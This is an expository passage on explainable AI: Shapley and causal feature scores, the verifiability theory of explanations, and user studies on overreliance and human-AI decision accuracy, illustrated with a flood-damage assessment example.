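Setting the roof edge gives us no information about the water, so the expected score stays at 0.50 and the roof gets no credit. Lundberg and Lee proposed this calculation as an approximation to their own, on the assumption that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is itself the right quantity.

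They are right about the model, because scores calculated this way summarise what happens when someone changes the inputs. In the earlier toy example, the 0.60 for water is the average result of adding water to a dry house with a regular roof edge and adding it to one with an irregular edge. Anyone with access to the AI could run both experiments. The average is a causal quantity, but it is less informative than the separate results because one can't tell from it whether removing the water would flip the advice.

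However, these scores do not show what causes what in the world, as Janzing and colleagues acknowledge. They distinguish an object's true features from the values fed into the algorithm, and they intervene only on those values. The only causal knowledge they need is that inputs cause outputs. They add that in the world outside the computer, the thing the AI predicts may cause the features. For example, damage makes the roof edge irregular, and the irregular edge then raises the AI's damage score. Straightening the edge would lower the score but leave the walls as weak as before.

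The same goes for the water. The toy AI receives the same two inputs for the sound house with the old pond as for a house that the flood ruined. For both houses, removing the water reverses the advice, while making the roof edge regular does not. A better method of explaining the model could not tell the two houses apart, because every experiment on the AI gives the same result for identical inputs.

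### Adding knowledge of the world to the scores

A reader who takes the scores for causes in the world can go badly wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. Martin and Haufe give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In their example 15% of patients have diabetes, and C averages 60.

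Suppose the reading is 130. After an average breakfast, the expected reading is 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, and the probability of diabetes is about 21%. After a small breakfast (C = 20), the expected readings are 93 and 133, so the probability is over 99%. After a large one (C = 100), they are 125 and 165, and the probability is below 0.1%. A large breakfast explains the high reading, so diabetes is less likely. In standard Shapley values, carbohydrates therefore count against diabetes, and a careless reader might conclude that a big breakfast prevents diabetes.

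A pond would have the same effect in an AI that also used the earlier image. Suppose 30% of houses flooded and 20% have ponds, with no connection between the two. About 68% of houses with visible water flooded, but only 30% of those that also have a pond did. The AI would therefore treat a pond as evidence against damage, even though a pond doesn't protect a house.

Martin and Haufe avoid the misreading by treating the other features as interventions when studying one feature. If someone *sets* the glucose level, breakfast carries no information about diabetes, and its score drops to zero. This requires giving the software the information that breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose.

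Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, add causal knowledge for a different reason. They object that methods like Janzing and colleagues' show only direct effects and so ignore root causes. Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season, so it makes the same prediction for an autumn day and a winter day that are both 13 °C. But 13 °C is cold for autumn and warm for winter, and people usually explain an event by comparing it with what is normal.

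To illustrate the difference, suppose the model predicts ten more rentals for each extra degree, and the average temperature is 11 °C over the whole year, 15 °C in autumn and 5 °C in winter. On both days the model predicts 20 more rentals than average.

| | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature | Winter: season | Winter: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions on the inputs only | 0 | +20 | 0 | +20 |
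| Causal Shapley values | +20 | 0 | −30 | +50 |
| All indirect credit to the root cause | +40 | −20 | −60 | +80 |

The second row uses the rule Heskes and colleagues propose. They let the season change the temperature, as it does in the world, and average over both orders of adding the features. The third row always adds the season first. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) introduced that kind of ordering in *Asymmetric Shapley values* and used it on a network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but it had the largest value of any feature when the researchers placed age, sex, race and native country before features such as marital status and occupation. Heskes and colleagues say the choice between the second and third rows may depend on the context.

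All these methods need causal knowledge that the data may not contain. Heskes and colleagues construct four causal structures that produce the same distribution of features but call for different explanations. In one, the first feature causes the second; in another, the second causes the first; in a third, a hidden cause affects both; and in the fourth, each affects the other. *shapr* (2025), a software package that computes both kinds of causal score, therefore requires users to provide an ordering of the features. For causal Shapley values, users must also specify where hidden common causes act. Frye and colleagues point out that people who build AI systems hardly ever know the full causal structure of their data, and designed their method to work with partial knowledge.

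Even with a correct causal structure, the numbers for the bicycles divide up the model's prediction, so they explain that prediction whether or not it is right.

### Explanations of the case

"Flood water reached the walls and weakened them" is a claim about one house, not about the AI, and the analyst can check its consequences. If it is true, the land beside the walls was dry before the flood. If the earlier image shows the same water with the same outline, the water is a pond and the explanation is almost certainly wrong. That discovery would not count against the statement "without the visible water, the AI would not have advised 'major damage'".

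An explanation of the case may not reveal anything about how the AI reached its output. For example, the AI may have counted brown pixels in the street, while its explanation correctly describes what happened to the walls of a house. Such an explanation is unfaithful if it is presented as the AI's reasoning, but it can still help an analyst who only wants to know about the house.

People easily mistake feature-highlighting explanations for causal ones. Tešić and Hahn told participants about a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary, and about an AI that predicted he earned less than £30,000. One group also saw counterfactual explanations, such as that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant or rented a penthouse. Those participants were more willing to recommend such steps to Tom as a way to raise his salary. But they did not rate the features as better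 *predictors* of salary than participants who saw only the AI's prediction did, so the explanations seem to have changed their beliefs specifically about causes. The first experiment had only 93 participants and a fairly small effect, but a second with 271 found the same thing. In the second, a note that AI systems learn correlations, which need not be causes, brought the recommendations back down to the level of the group without explanations.

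### Why people want causes and contrasts

The confusion is understandable because people normally use explanations to talk about causes in the world. Tešić and Hahn cite psychological research in which people judged causes by imagining alternatives. For example, a runner takes a painkiller that causes fatigue and loses a race. People blame the painkiller more if she could have taken one without side effects than if the alternative would also have made her tired.

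The computer scientist Tim Miller brought this kind of research to explainable AI in an influential 2019 review. He argued that people ask contrastive questions ("Why did this happen, and not that?") and expect a selection of causes rather than a complete list, and that causes usually make a better explanation than probabilities.

The contrast can change the answer. Suppose the agency splits its grades so that scores from 0.5 to 0.8 mean "moderate damage" and only scores above 0.8 mean "major damage". The water is the answer to "Why major damage and not no damage?", because the score falls below 0.5 without it. The water and the roof edge are both good answers to "Why major and not moderate?", because the score also falls below 0.8, to 0.60, if the edge is regular. A heatmap of the house is the same for both questions.

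What people regard as normal also affects which causes they pick. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that structural equations alone don't capture most people's judgements about causes, and added a theory of what happens by default. Even if the same equations describe flood damage in two towns, residents may name different causes. They might name the weak walls if the river floods every spring, but would probably name the flood if the town had never flooded before.

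These findings concern what people ask for and find convincing, but a convincing explanation can be false. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo found that people favour explanations with one cause over explanations with two, and need disproportionately strong evidence to prefer the more complicated one. An analyst may therefore find "the flood weakened the walls" more satisfying than "the garden has always had a pond, and the roof was sagging before the flood", even when the second is true.

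### Where explanations of the case come from

One way to produce causal explanations is to have experts write the causal model by hand. Engineers list the variables and draw the arrows, software fills in the values from the two images, and a definition such as Halpern's identifies the actual causes. The explanation can be wrong if the list of variables is incomplete. If the engineers forget ponds, the model will attribute any visible water to the flood, even if the rest of the reasoning is correct. But people can inspect a hand-built model and notice what is missing, which is hard to do with a neural network.

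Experts can't draw the causal arrows between hundreds of features, so researchers have developed methods that learn causal structure from data. According to Frye and colleagues, the performance of these methods varies widely. Learning the structure is difficult because several structures can fit the same observations, as in the four examples of Heskes and colleagues. Houses near permanent water might have high damage grades because the water overflows, or because both ponds and floods occur on low ground. These two structures give different explanations for a damaged house beside a pond, and damage records alone may not show which is correct. Experiments would help, but they aren't feasible because they would require flooding a town.

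Another line of work explains systems that make a series of decisions, such as a self-driving car that has stopped behind a truck. The passenger may wonder if the car is waiting for the truck to move, waiting for a chance to pass or having technical trouble. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed and Goldman, 2022) presents a structural causal model of how such a system calculates which action to take. The model's variables include features of the current situation and the rewards and probabilities the system assigns to outcomes. An algorithm finds which of these variables caused the chosen action, and the software can insert them into sentence templates. An earlier method by Madumal and colleagues needed someone to supply the causal graph in advance, but this one derives the graph from the decision problem. Participants in a user study preferred its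 explanations to those of existing methods.

Explanations like these describe the system's plan, though they can sound like claims about the world. Suppose an AI schedules the agency's inspectors and sends them to the north bank first "because the bridge will close tomorrow". If the forecast caused this decision, the explanation is faithful, even if the forecast is wrong. To find out whether the bridge will close, the inspectors would have to ask the people who run it.

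The easiest method today is to have a language model write the explanation. This requires no causal graph, but the model can write "flood water reached the walls and weakened them" about any house in town, perhaps as readily about the house with the pond as about the flooded one. The sentence has the form of a causal explanation of the case, but the model may have produced it without comparing the two images, or because such sentences often accompany high damage grades. A wrong account of the flood will probably read as fluently as a right one. Developers can reduce the risk by having the model only put into words conclusions already drawn from a causal graph, though the explanation will then state any mistakes in the graph just as fluently.

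## When does an explanation give grounds to accept or reject the advice?

A heatmap or a fluent sentence about flood water can accompany either a right grade or a wrong one. To judge the advice, the analyst needs something she can check, with a result that depends on whether the advice is right. Fok and Weld (2023) developed this idea into a general theory in *In Search of Verifiability*, where they argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify whether the advice is correct.

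### The argument for verification

Fok and Weld consider a single decision in which an AI recommends an answer and a person has the last word. The goal is complementary performance. Their argument has five steps:

1. A person who can't tell right advice from wrong has to treat all of it alike. If she accepts everything, she does as well as the AI, and if she ignores everything, she does as well as she would alone.
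2. She could tell them apart by solving every case herself, but then the AI saves her no work.
3. An explanation therefore helps only if it makes checking the advice cheaper than solving the case. She can then accept advice that passes and spend her effort on the rest.
4. Most explanations in the research literature describe how the model reached its output, and this seldom shows whether the output is correct.
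5. Many tasks allow no cheap check, whatever the explanation.

A maze illustrates the third step. Suppose an AI advises that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the only way to check is to solve the maze. If the AI highlights the path, anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to computer science problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. For example, colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match may take an enormous search, but checking a finished map only requires looking at each border once.

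The maze path is itself a highlight, so the theory doesn't rule out highlights. Fok and Weld also give the example of an AI that says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia. That sentence answers the question, so the reader can accept the AI's answer. But if an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, those words don't establish the review's overall verdict, and the reader still doesn't know that it ends by calling the film terrible.

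An odd-looking highlight can also accompany correct advice. The analyst may then reject a correct grade. Even if she doesn't, she has to study the house from scratch and saves no time.

Whether an explanation allows verification also depends on the question. If a maze has three exits and the AI names the nearest one, a highlighted path to that exit shows only that someone can reach it. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest paths to all three exits to verify the answer. Flood water against the walls of a building is a reason to expect damage, but it doesn't show whether the damage is major or moderate.

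The first step of the argument is slightly too strong, because people sometimes know in advance where a machine is weak. Fok and Weld themselves mention that experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow, where they can outperform the camera without any explanation from it.

### The record of 29 comparisons

To support the theory, Fok and Weld listed 29 pairs of a study and a task, and marked whether the explanations allowed verification.

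| | Complementary performance | Unclear | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation did not | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The three unclear results come from studies in which people also did better than either the AI alone or people alone when they saw the advice and a confidence score without an explanation. The table classifies the explanations in 18 of the 21 failures as feature scores or heatmaps. Four of the five successes used written rationales for answers to questions, and the fifth used the highlighted path through a maze.

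The perfect split is a reason for some suspicion, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public. Some of their labels are also rough. For example, they list the food study by Buçinca and colleagues under "feature importance", although its explanations were similar photographs and lists of ingredients. All five successes were puzzles or factual questions, while the failures included predictions of income, crime and prices, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. The table also has no category for causal explanations, so it can't show whether causal explanations do better than highlights.

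### What a check is worth

Verification doesn't have to be conclusive. Fok and Weld describe it as a spectrum, and suggest that a highlight covering 90% of a maze path would still save enough work to be useful. A check's *likelihood ratio* measures where it falls on that spectrum. The ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds that the claim is true before the check by this ratio gives the odds after it.

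Suppose the flood AI is right about 80% of houses (an invented figure), so the odds that a given grade is right are 4 to 1. If its heatmaps look the same whether the grade is right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1, and studying them leaves the probability at 0.80.

Now suppose the explanation is "flood water stood against the walls", and she checks it by looking for dry ground in the earlier image. The claim passes in 90% of the cases where the advice is right; the other 10% include ruined houses that also have a pond. It passes in 30% of the cases where the advice is wrong, for instance because water reached the house but the walls held.

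- A pass is 0.90 / 0.30 = 3 times as likely if the advice is right. The odds rise from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1, a probability of about 0.92.
- A fail is 0.10 / 0.70 = one seventh as likely if the advice is right. The odds fall to 4 to 7, a probability of about 0.36.

If there are only two possible grades, she should accept the advice after a pass and reject it after a fail. Out of 100 houses, she accepts 72 right grades and rejects 14 wrong ones, so she gets 86 right instead of 80. She also wrongly rejects 8 right grades. The gain of 6 is the difference between the 14 and the 8, and it disappears easily:

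| AI right | Right advice that passes | Wrong advice that passes | Probability right after a pass | Probability right after a fail | Accuracy if she follows the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 30% | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| 80% | 90% | 60% | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 90% | 75% | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 80% | 80% | 30% | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 95% | 90% | 30% | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
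| 60% | 90% | 30% | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Rejecting advice that fails the check helps only if that advice is wrong more often than right. In the second row it is right exactly half the time, so the check doesn't help. In the next three rows it is right more than half the time, and an analyst who rejects it does worse than one who accepts everything. With the original pass rates of 90% and 30%, the check helps only if the AI is right for fewer than 87.5% of houses. A check that was useful with a mediocre AI can therefore do harm after the agency installs a better one.

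These calculations weight both kinds of error equally. If leaving a family in a ruined house is twice as bad as sending an inspector unnecessarily, the analyst should reject "major damage" only when its probability is below one third, so a failed check that leaves the probability at 0.36 shouldn't change her decision.

A failed check can still be useful when it doesn't justify rejection, because she can use it to decide which houses to study closely. In the third row of the table, 13 houses fail and the AI is right about 8 of them. If she studies those 13 closely and gets 11 right, her total is 83.

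Heatmaps can also have a ratio other than 1. Fok and Weld mention an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. Suppose the flood heatmap highlights something equally absurd, such as a parked car, in 10% of wrong cases and 1% of right ones. The ratio of 10 to 1 makes this strong evidence against the advice. But it happens for only about 3 houses in 100, and she would get about one more house right by rejecting the advice for those.

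### The cost of checking

People can ignore an explanation even when it contains everything they need to check the AI's advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and tested this in five online experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's suggested path highlighted, which crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

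On small mazes (10 by 10 squares), the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance, meaning how often people accepted wrong advice. These mazes are so easy that tracing a path takes little less effort than finding one. On medium mazes (25 by 25), the researchers had predicted that the path would reduce overreliance, but they found no reliable reduction. On large mazes (50 by 50), the path reduced overreliance, and an exploratory analysis found that accuracy also rose. Both groups had AI advice, so this result shows that advice with the path was better than advice alone. It doesn't directly show that a person with AI does better than a person working alone, although Fok and Weld count it as complementary performance.

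The second experiment replaced the highlight with written directions ("left, up, right, up..."). The directions describe the same route, but people have to map every word onto the maze. People accepted wrong advice more often with the directions than with the highlight, on both medium and large mazes. In an exploratory comparison, the directions were no better than advice with no explanation. Causal explanations may have the same problem, because they usually come as sentences that the reader has to match against an image.

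A third, exploratory experiment made errors almost impossible to miss by colouring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted wrong advice.

The benefit of being right also matters. In the fourth experiment, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they accepted wrong advice less often at the higher rate. This may be because checking was worth more. Someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 80% of the time can improve their accuracy by at most 20 percentage points by checking, which is worth 0.2 cents a maze at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one.

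Finally, the researchers had 76 people choose between doing mazes with unexplained advice for 100 credits and doing them with explained advice for fewer credits. They adjusted the smaller amount after each choice. People gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

These experiments show that effort and reward affect overreliance. They are less informative about ordinary heatmaps because the maze path was a perfect explanation that always crossed a wall when the advice was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that methods such as SHAP give only a rough idea of what influenced the output and don't necessarily reveal whether the output is correct.

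In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to compare different designs for explanations of that sort, but found that many participants had barely looked at the explanations. The 283 people in their analysis predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each person gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about 11 of 15 students. Its answers were preset in the first round and came from a simple statistical model, which the researchers had deliberately weakened, in the second. Some participants saw only the advice, and others also saw feature scores as colours in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

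Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. Spillner and colleagues had hidden an instruction in one explanation telling people to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw that explanation missed the instruction. This was a harsh test, because the explanation came with the easiest student in the set, and everyone who saw it had already given the correct answer, which the AI then confirmed. The researchers themselves concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well.

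People spent only about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with their first one. That is sensible if reading takes effort and disagreement is the main reason to do it. But it means they are least likely to read the explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer only about 1.4 times as often when it was right (48%) as when it was wrong (34%). They took about four times as long with the text explanation as with no explanation, but the extra reading didn't solve this problem. They were far more willing to switch after reading the text, and among those with no experience of AI, text readers switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. This analysis was exploratory and the subgroups were small, but a plausible reason for the result is that a list of influential features,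 in any format, gives the reader little to check.

### What the reader has to know

Tracing a maze path works because everyone knows that paths can't cross walls. Chacha Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) proved in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that some such knowledge is necessary. They distinguish three things a person may want to know about a case: the correct answer, the model's answer, and whether the two differ. Software computes most explanations from the model alone. Once a person has seen the model's answer, such an explanation gives her no further information about the correct answer unless she knows something about the task herself.

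They illustrate this with an alien who can't read any human language and has to sort articles by topic. An AI labels an article "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that this string of symbols leads the AI to choose that label, but it can't tell whether the label is right, so its best policy is to accept every label. The proof assumes that the AI's answer is the best guess anyone could extract from the model, and it applies to tasks where people don't know the answer in advance.

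Chacha Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of knowledge the analyst can use. She may know which features are *relevant*, for example that a parked car has no bearing on damage. She may also know the *mechanism*, such as that standing water weakens walls. An explanation can let her check the advice against this knowledge, which helps if the knowledge is correct.

Another option is to add information from outside the model to the explanation. They suggest reporting how accurate the model has been when it relied on a particular feature. In the flood example, the screen could show that the engineers confirmed 60% of past "major damage" grades that depended on visible water, which is information even the alien could use.

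They also ran an experiment with 242 people, who saw a simulated AI's prediction of whether someone earned over $50,000, based on age and education. Participants accepted its advice 54% of the time. When the labels read "feature A" and "feature B", so that nobody could apply what they knew about incomes, acceptance rose to 71%. Among 70 people who believed that education matters more than age, acceptance was 91% when the AI highlighted education and 84% when it gave the same advice but highlighted age. The experiment shows that people use their knowledge when they read an explanation, but it can't show whether their decisions improve, because the profiles were invented and had no correct answers.

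Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, watched people do this. They asked 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, to think aloud while judging either incomes from census profiles or professions from short biographies. People overrode the advice in three ways:

- They had a strong view of the answer. One participant knew that some truck drivers earn well and decided to ignore the AI's prediction.
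- They found fault with the explanation, for instance because it gave a feature too much weight.
- They saw signs that the AI was unreliable on this case.

All participants first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases with advice from an AI that was right on 10 of them. The explanation was a set of LIME scores for half the cases and, for the other half, the two most similar training cases, each shown with the AI's prediction and the correct answer.

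| Accuracy | Person alone | AI alone | With feature scores | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 62.5% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

When shown similar cases, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. Fok and Weld cite this study in their text but leave it out of their table, where it would fit awkwardly because seeing two similar people doesn't verify a person's income. If participants had copied the correct answers of the similar cases, they would have scored 63% and 60%.

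The published counts show that the gain came from instances in which the AI had been wrong about both similar cases. This happened in 23 of the 78 instances in which its current advice was wrong, and in none of the 130 in which it was right, so the likelihood ratio was very high. People used this evidence. They reached the correct answer in 20 of those 23 instances, but in only 14 of the other 55 with wrong advice. The similar cases came with correct answers, which are information from outside the model, as Chacha Chen and colleagues' proof requires.

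The AI's advice was also more likely to be wrong when the feature scores for and against its answer nearly cancelled out. By the researchers' cut-off, this happened about three times as often with wrong advice (41 of 78 instances) as with right advice (23 of 130). Few participants noticed this warning sign. They found the correct answer in 22% of the wrong-advice instances that had it and 19% of those that didn't.

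Noticing this warning might not have helped them outside the experiment, where the AI was more accurate. The AI was right on 81% of ordinary income profiles, and it would still have been right on about 62% of those with the warning. Accepting the advice would still have been the better choice, as the proof implies for an explanation drawn from the model alone.

The study had 26 participants and no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it can't show how much the similar cases contributed. Valerie Chen and colleagues describe their statistics as exploratory. The study is still a good reason to prefer the graded version of the theory, in which an explanation helps if it changes the odds enough to change a decision, over the strict version, in which it helps only if it lets people check the answer.

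### Is the theory circular?

If an explanation counts as verifiable whenever people make good decisions with it, the theory is true by definition. Fok and Weld admit that the theory may look self-evident, and the labels in their table, which were assigned after the fact, do not rule out this circularity.

The theory can be tested, and could prove wrong, if researchers measure verifiability before looking at the decisions. For the flood AI, one group of analysts could apply the check to houses that engineers have already inspected. This would show how often right and wrong advice passes the check, and how long each check takes. Researchers could then use these figures to predict how much a second group gains from the explanation, and compare the prediction with the actual gain.

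Vasconcelos and colleagues came close to this. They decided in advance which mazes and explanations would take a lot of effort to check, and registered most of their predictions before collecting data. The prediction about medium mazes failed, which couldn't have happened if the theory were circular, so at least their version, which is about effort, avoids that problem.

### Outcomes that nobody can check yet

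The correct exit from a maze and the damage to a flooded house are already settled when the person decides, but whether a prisoner will reoffend after release is not. Fok and Weld give the example of two loan applicants with identical files. The AI gives the same advice about both, but one repays and the other defaults. Under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting that advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the applicants apart.

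They would therefore judge reliance by the person's strategy, which should be to accept the advice when she can expect the AI to do better than she would. If the AI is right 99.999% of the time and she is right 60% of the time, accepting its advice is reasonable even if that advice turns out to be wrong.

The likelihood-ratio version of the theory covers these tasks, but explanations can't remove all the uncertainty in them. Suppose 70% of people with a certain record reoffend, and nothing knowable at the time separates them from the other 30%. Advice that such a person will reoffend is right 70% of the time, and no explanation can improve on that. But an explanation could still reveal that the AI counted a conviction belonging to another man with the same name. A judge can check that without waiting for the outcome, and finding the error changes the odds that the advice is right.

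### Does faithfulness matter?

Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out a justification afterwards. A listener can rely on that justification if it is a valid proof, even though it doesn't describe how they found the answer. The maze experiments are an extreme case because they used no real AI. The highlighted path couldn't reflect any AI's reasoning, but it still helped people catch errors.

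This is right about explanations of the case, which the analyst can check against the world even if they don't describe the AI's reasoning.

An explanation needs to be faithful to the AI's reasoning when the reader draws conclusions from that reasoning. An analyst who rejects a grade because the heatmap marks a parked car is assuming that the car influenced the grade. If it didn't, the heatmap gives her no reason to reject the grade. Participants in Valerie Chen and colleagues' study relied on the same assumption when they found fault with feature weights, one of the three ways in which they overrode advice. Fok and Weld also accept that faithful explanations may help people learn an AI's strengths and weaknesses over many decisions.

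Unfaithful explanations can also let wrong advice pass the check more often, even if every claim in them is true and easy to check. Software that can cite any supporting fact may pick ones that are also true of sound houses, such as "the house stands on low ground". In the invented figures above, the analyst's gain disappears once wrong advice passes 60% of the time, even though she has checked every claim and found most of them true.

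## What have user studies found about highlighting?

In most experiments, highlights have done little to help people tell right advice from wrong. Sometimes they make people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it is right, and in one field experiment highlights accompanied worse decisions. There are exceptions, and defenders of highlighting can fairly object to how some of the tests were run.

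To measure the effect of highlights, an experiment needs a group that sees the AI's advice without them. Advice alone often raises accuracy, so if a study compares "AI with highlights" only with "no AI", the apparent effect of the highlights will include any gain from the advice itself.

### Words in a text

Another problem with many early studies was that their AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people copy it raised their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by using AI systems about as accurate as their participants. People judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, or answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. The explanations highlighted the words that counted most in the reviews and gave reasons written by experts for the test answers.

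People working with the AI did better than people or the AI did alone, but they did just as well when the AI showed only its answer and its confidence. The explanations made people accept the AI's answers more often, whether those answers were right or wrong, as explanation A does in the flood example. Because the AI was no better than its users, accepting more of its answers brought no net gain. Explanations written by experts had the same effect, so the problem can't be only that machines write poor explanations.

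Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, made a similar comparison for highlights alone. BERT, a small language model by today's standards (about 335 million parameters), answered questions about short encyclopedia passages. The researchers chose the questions so that half its answers were wrong. They produced machine highlights with Integrated Gradients and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. The latter passes the output back through the network's layers and divides it among the words. For human highlights, they had 40 people answer questions about the passages and mark or write down what supported their answers. The human and machine highlights overlapped by only 21%, and the machine highlights were more scattered.

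Then 136 other people judged BERT's answers and corrected those they thought were wrong. Each saw one of seven versions, which included highlights, written explanations and controls with no explanation. One question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the machine highlighted "posthumously declared" near the end of the passage. Those words support the answer in a way, but the previous clause says his son gave him the title Khagan after his death, and a reader who goes straight to the highlight can easily miss it.

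Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the machine ones, but the groups did not differ reliably in how well they judged the answers. If anything, the people who saw Integrated Gradients scored highest on the task, although it got the lowest marks for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust. Two control groups with no explanation also did better than the groups with human highlights. Across the experiment, people who trusted the AI less and liked the explanations less made better decisions.

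The study's design partly explains this result. People benefit from distrusting an AI that is wrong half the time, and with about 19 people in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference between highlights. However, participants found the explanations of right answers more helpful than those of wrong ones. The explanations may have contained clues to whether the answers were right, or participants may have already worked out which answers were right and rated the explanations accordingly.

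### Features in a table

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 300 people recruited online did one of two tasks based on real records. Half judged whether a person had a high or low income, with advice from a neural network that was right about 84% of the time. The other half judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, with advice from a simpler model that was right about 69% of the time. Each person judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

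A third of the participants had no AI, a third saw the AI's advice, and a third saw the advice with an "anchor", a short rule naming a few features that are enough to produce the prediction, almost regardless of the other features' values. Like a highlight, an anchor picks out features, but it doesn't score them.

On the income task, AI advice raised accuracy both with and without a rule, and the two AI groups did not differ reliably. The researchers point out that without the advice-only group, they would have concluded that the explanations worked. On the reoffending task, people with either kind of advice were no more accurate than people without AI. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to detect its errors, but the rules didn't improve it. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI scored higher than the AI, and 10 of those 14 had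 seen no explanation. The rules added no meaningful time to people's decisions, which suggests that many participants barely read them.

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, got a better result when they compared several kinds of explanation on two tasks, predicting whether defendants would reoffend and predicting which type of forest covers a piece of land. According to Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, scores showing how much each feature contributed helped people accept correct predictions and reject incorrect ones, while similar examples did not. The benefits were mainly on the reoffending task. This fits the argument that people need some knowledge of the subject to benefit from an explanation, since most people have some idea of what makes a crime more likely but very little idea of what grows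 at a given altitude. However, Alufaisan and colleagues also used a reoffending task and found no benefit. Scores may work better than rules, or one of the two results may be due to chance.

In a more recent comparison, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) also found a mildly favourable result for feature scores. They combined data from two of their own experiments, one on loan applications (146 people) and one on job applications (96 people). Participants saw a prediction, the model's confidence in it, and either SHAP-style scores for that case or a broader description of the model, such as its rules. Correct and incorrect predictions were both common.

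When the AI was right, people who saw feature scores were more likely to decide correctly. The published coefficients imply a rise from about 49% to 59% when the model's confidence was low, and from about 73% to 81% when it was high. Whether the confidence figure was high or low made a bigger difference than the explanation. Since a correct decision in these cases means accepting the advice, the scores may simply have made the advice more persuasive.

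For wrong advice, Cau and Spano looked only at cases in which the model's reported confidence was also low. In these cases, feature scores seemed to make people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, as measured by a short questionnaire, less likely to accept the advice, and people who do enjoy it more likely to. People who like to think things through may use the scores to build a case for the wrong answer. But this finding rests on 133 decisions and is barely significant. The sizes of the effects are also unclear. The paper reports that scores cut the acceptance of wrong advice from 28% to 11% in the first group, but its coefficients for the hiring task imply roughly 81% and 62%. Because every participant saw some explanation, neither result can show whether feature scores are better than no explanation.

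### Regions of an image

Casolin and colleagues tested SHAP on photographs of birds. Their 274 participants, mostly psychology students and online workers, named the species in 12 photographs using a reference picture of each species. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's, and answered again. The AI was right on 7 of the 12. Some participants saw only its answer. Others also saw SHAP highlights, two similar photographs from the AI's training data, or those two photographs with SHAP highlights on them.

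The last two columns of the table give relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, the two measures from the first section.

| | Accuracy, before and after advice | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 59.7% → 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| SHAP highlights | 61.4% → 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar photographs | 58.1% → 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 57.8% → 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

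People with SHAP highlights did slightly worse than people with plain advice on both measures, though chance could explain the differences. The similar photographs had a clearer effect. People who saw them, with or without highlights, switched to right advice more often than people with SHAP alone, and resisted wrong advice less often than people with no explanation. So the photographs made the AI more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. In every group, including the one with no explanation, people's final answers were better than both the AI's answers and their own first answers, a result called complementary performance.

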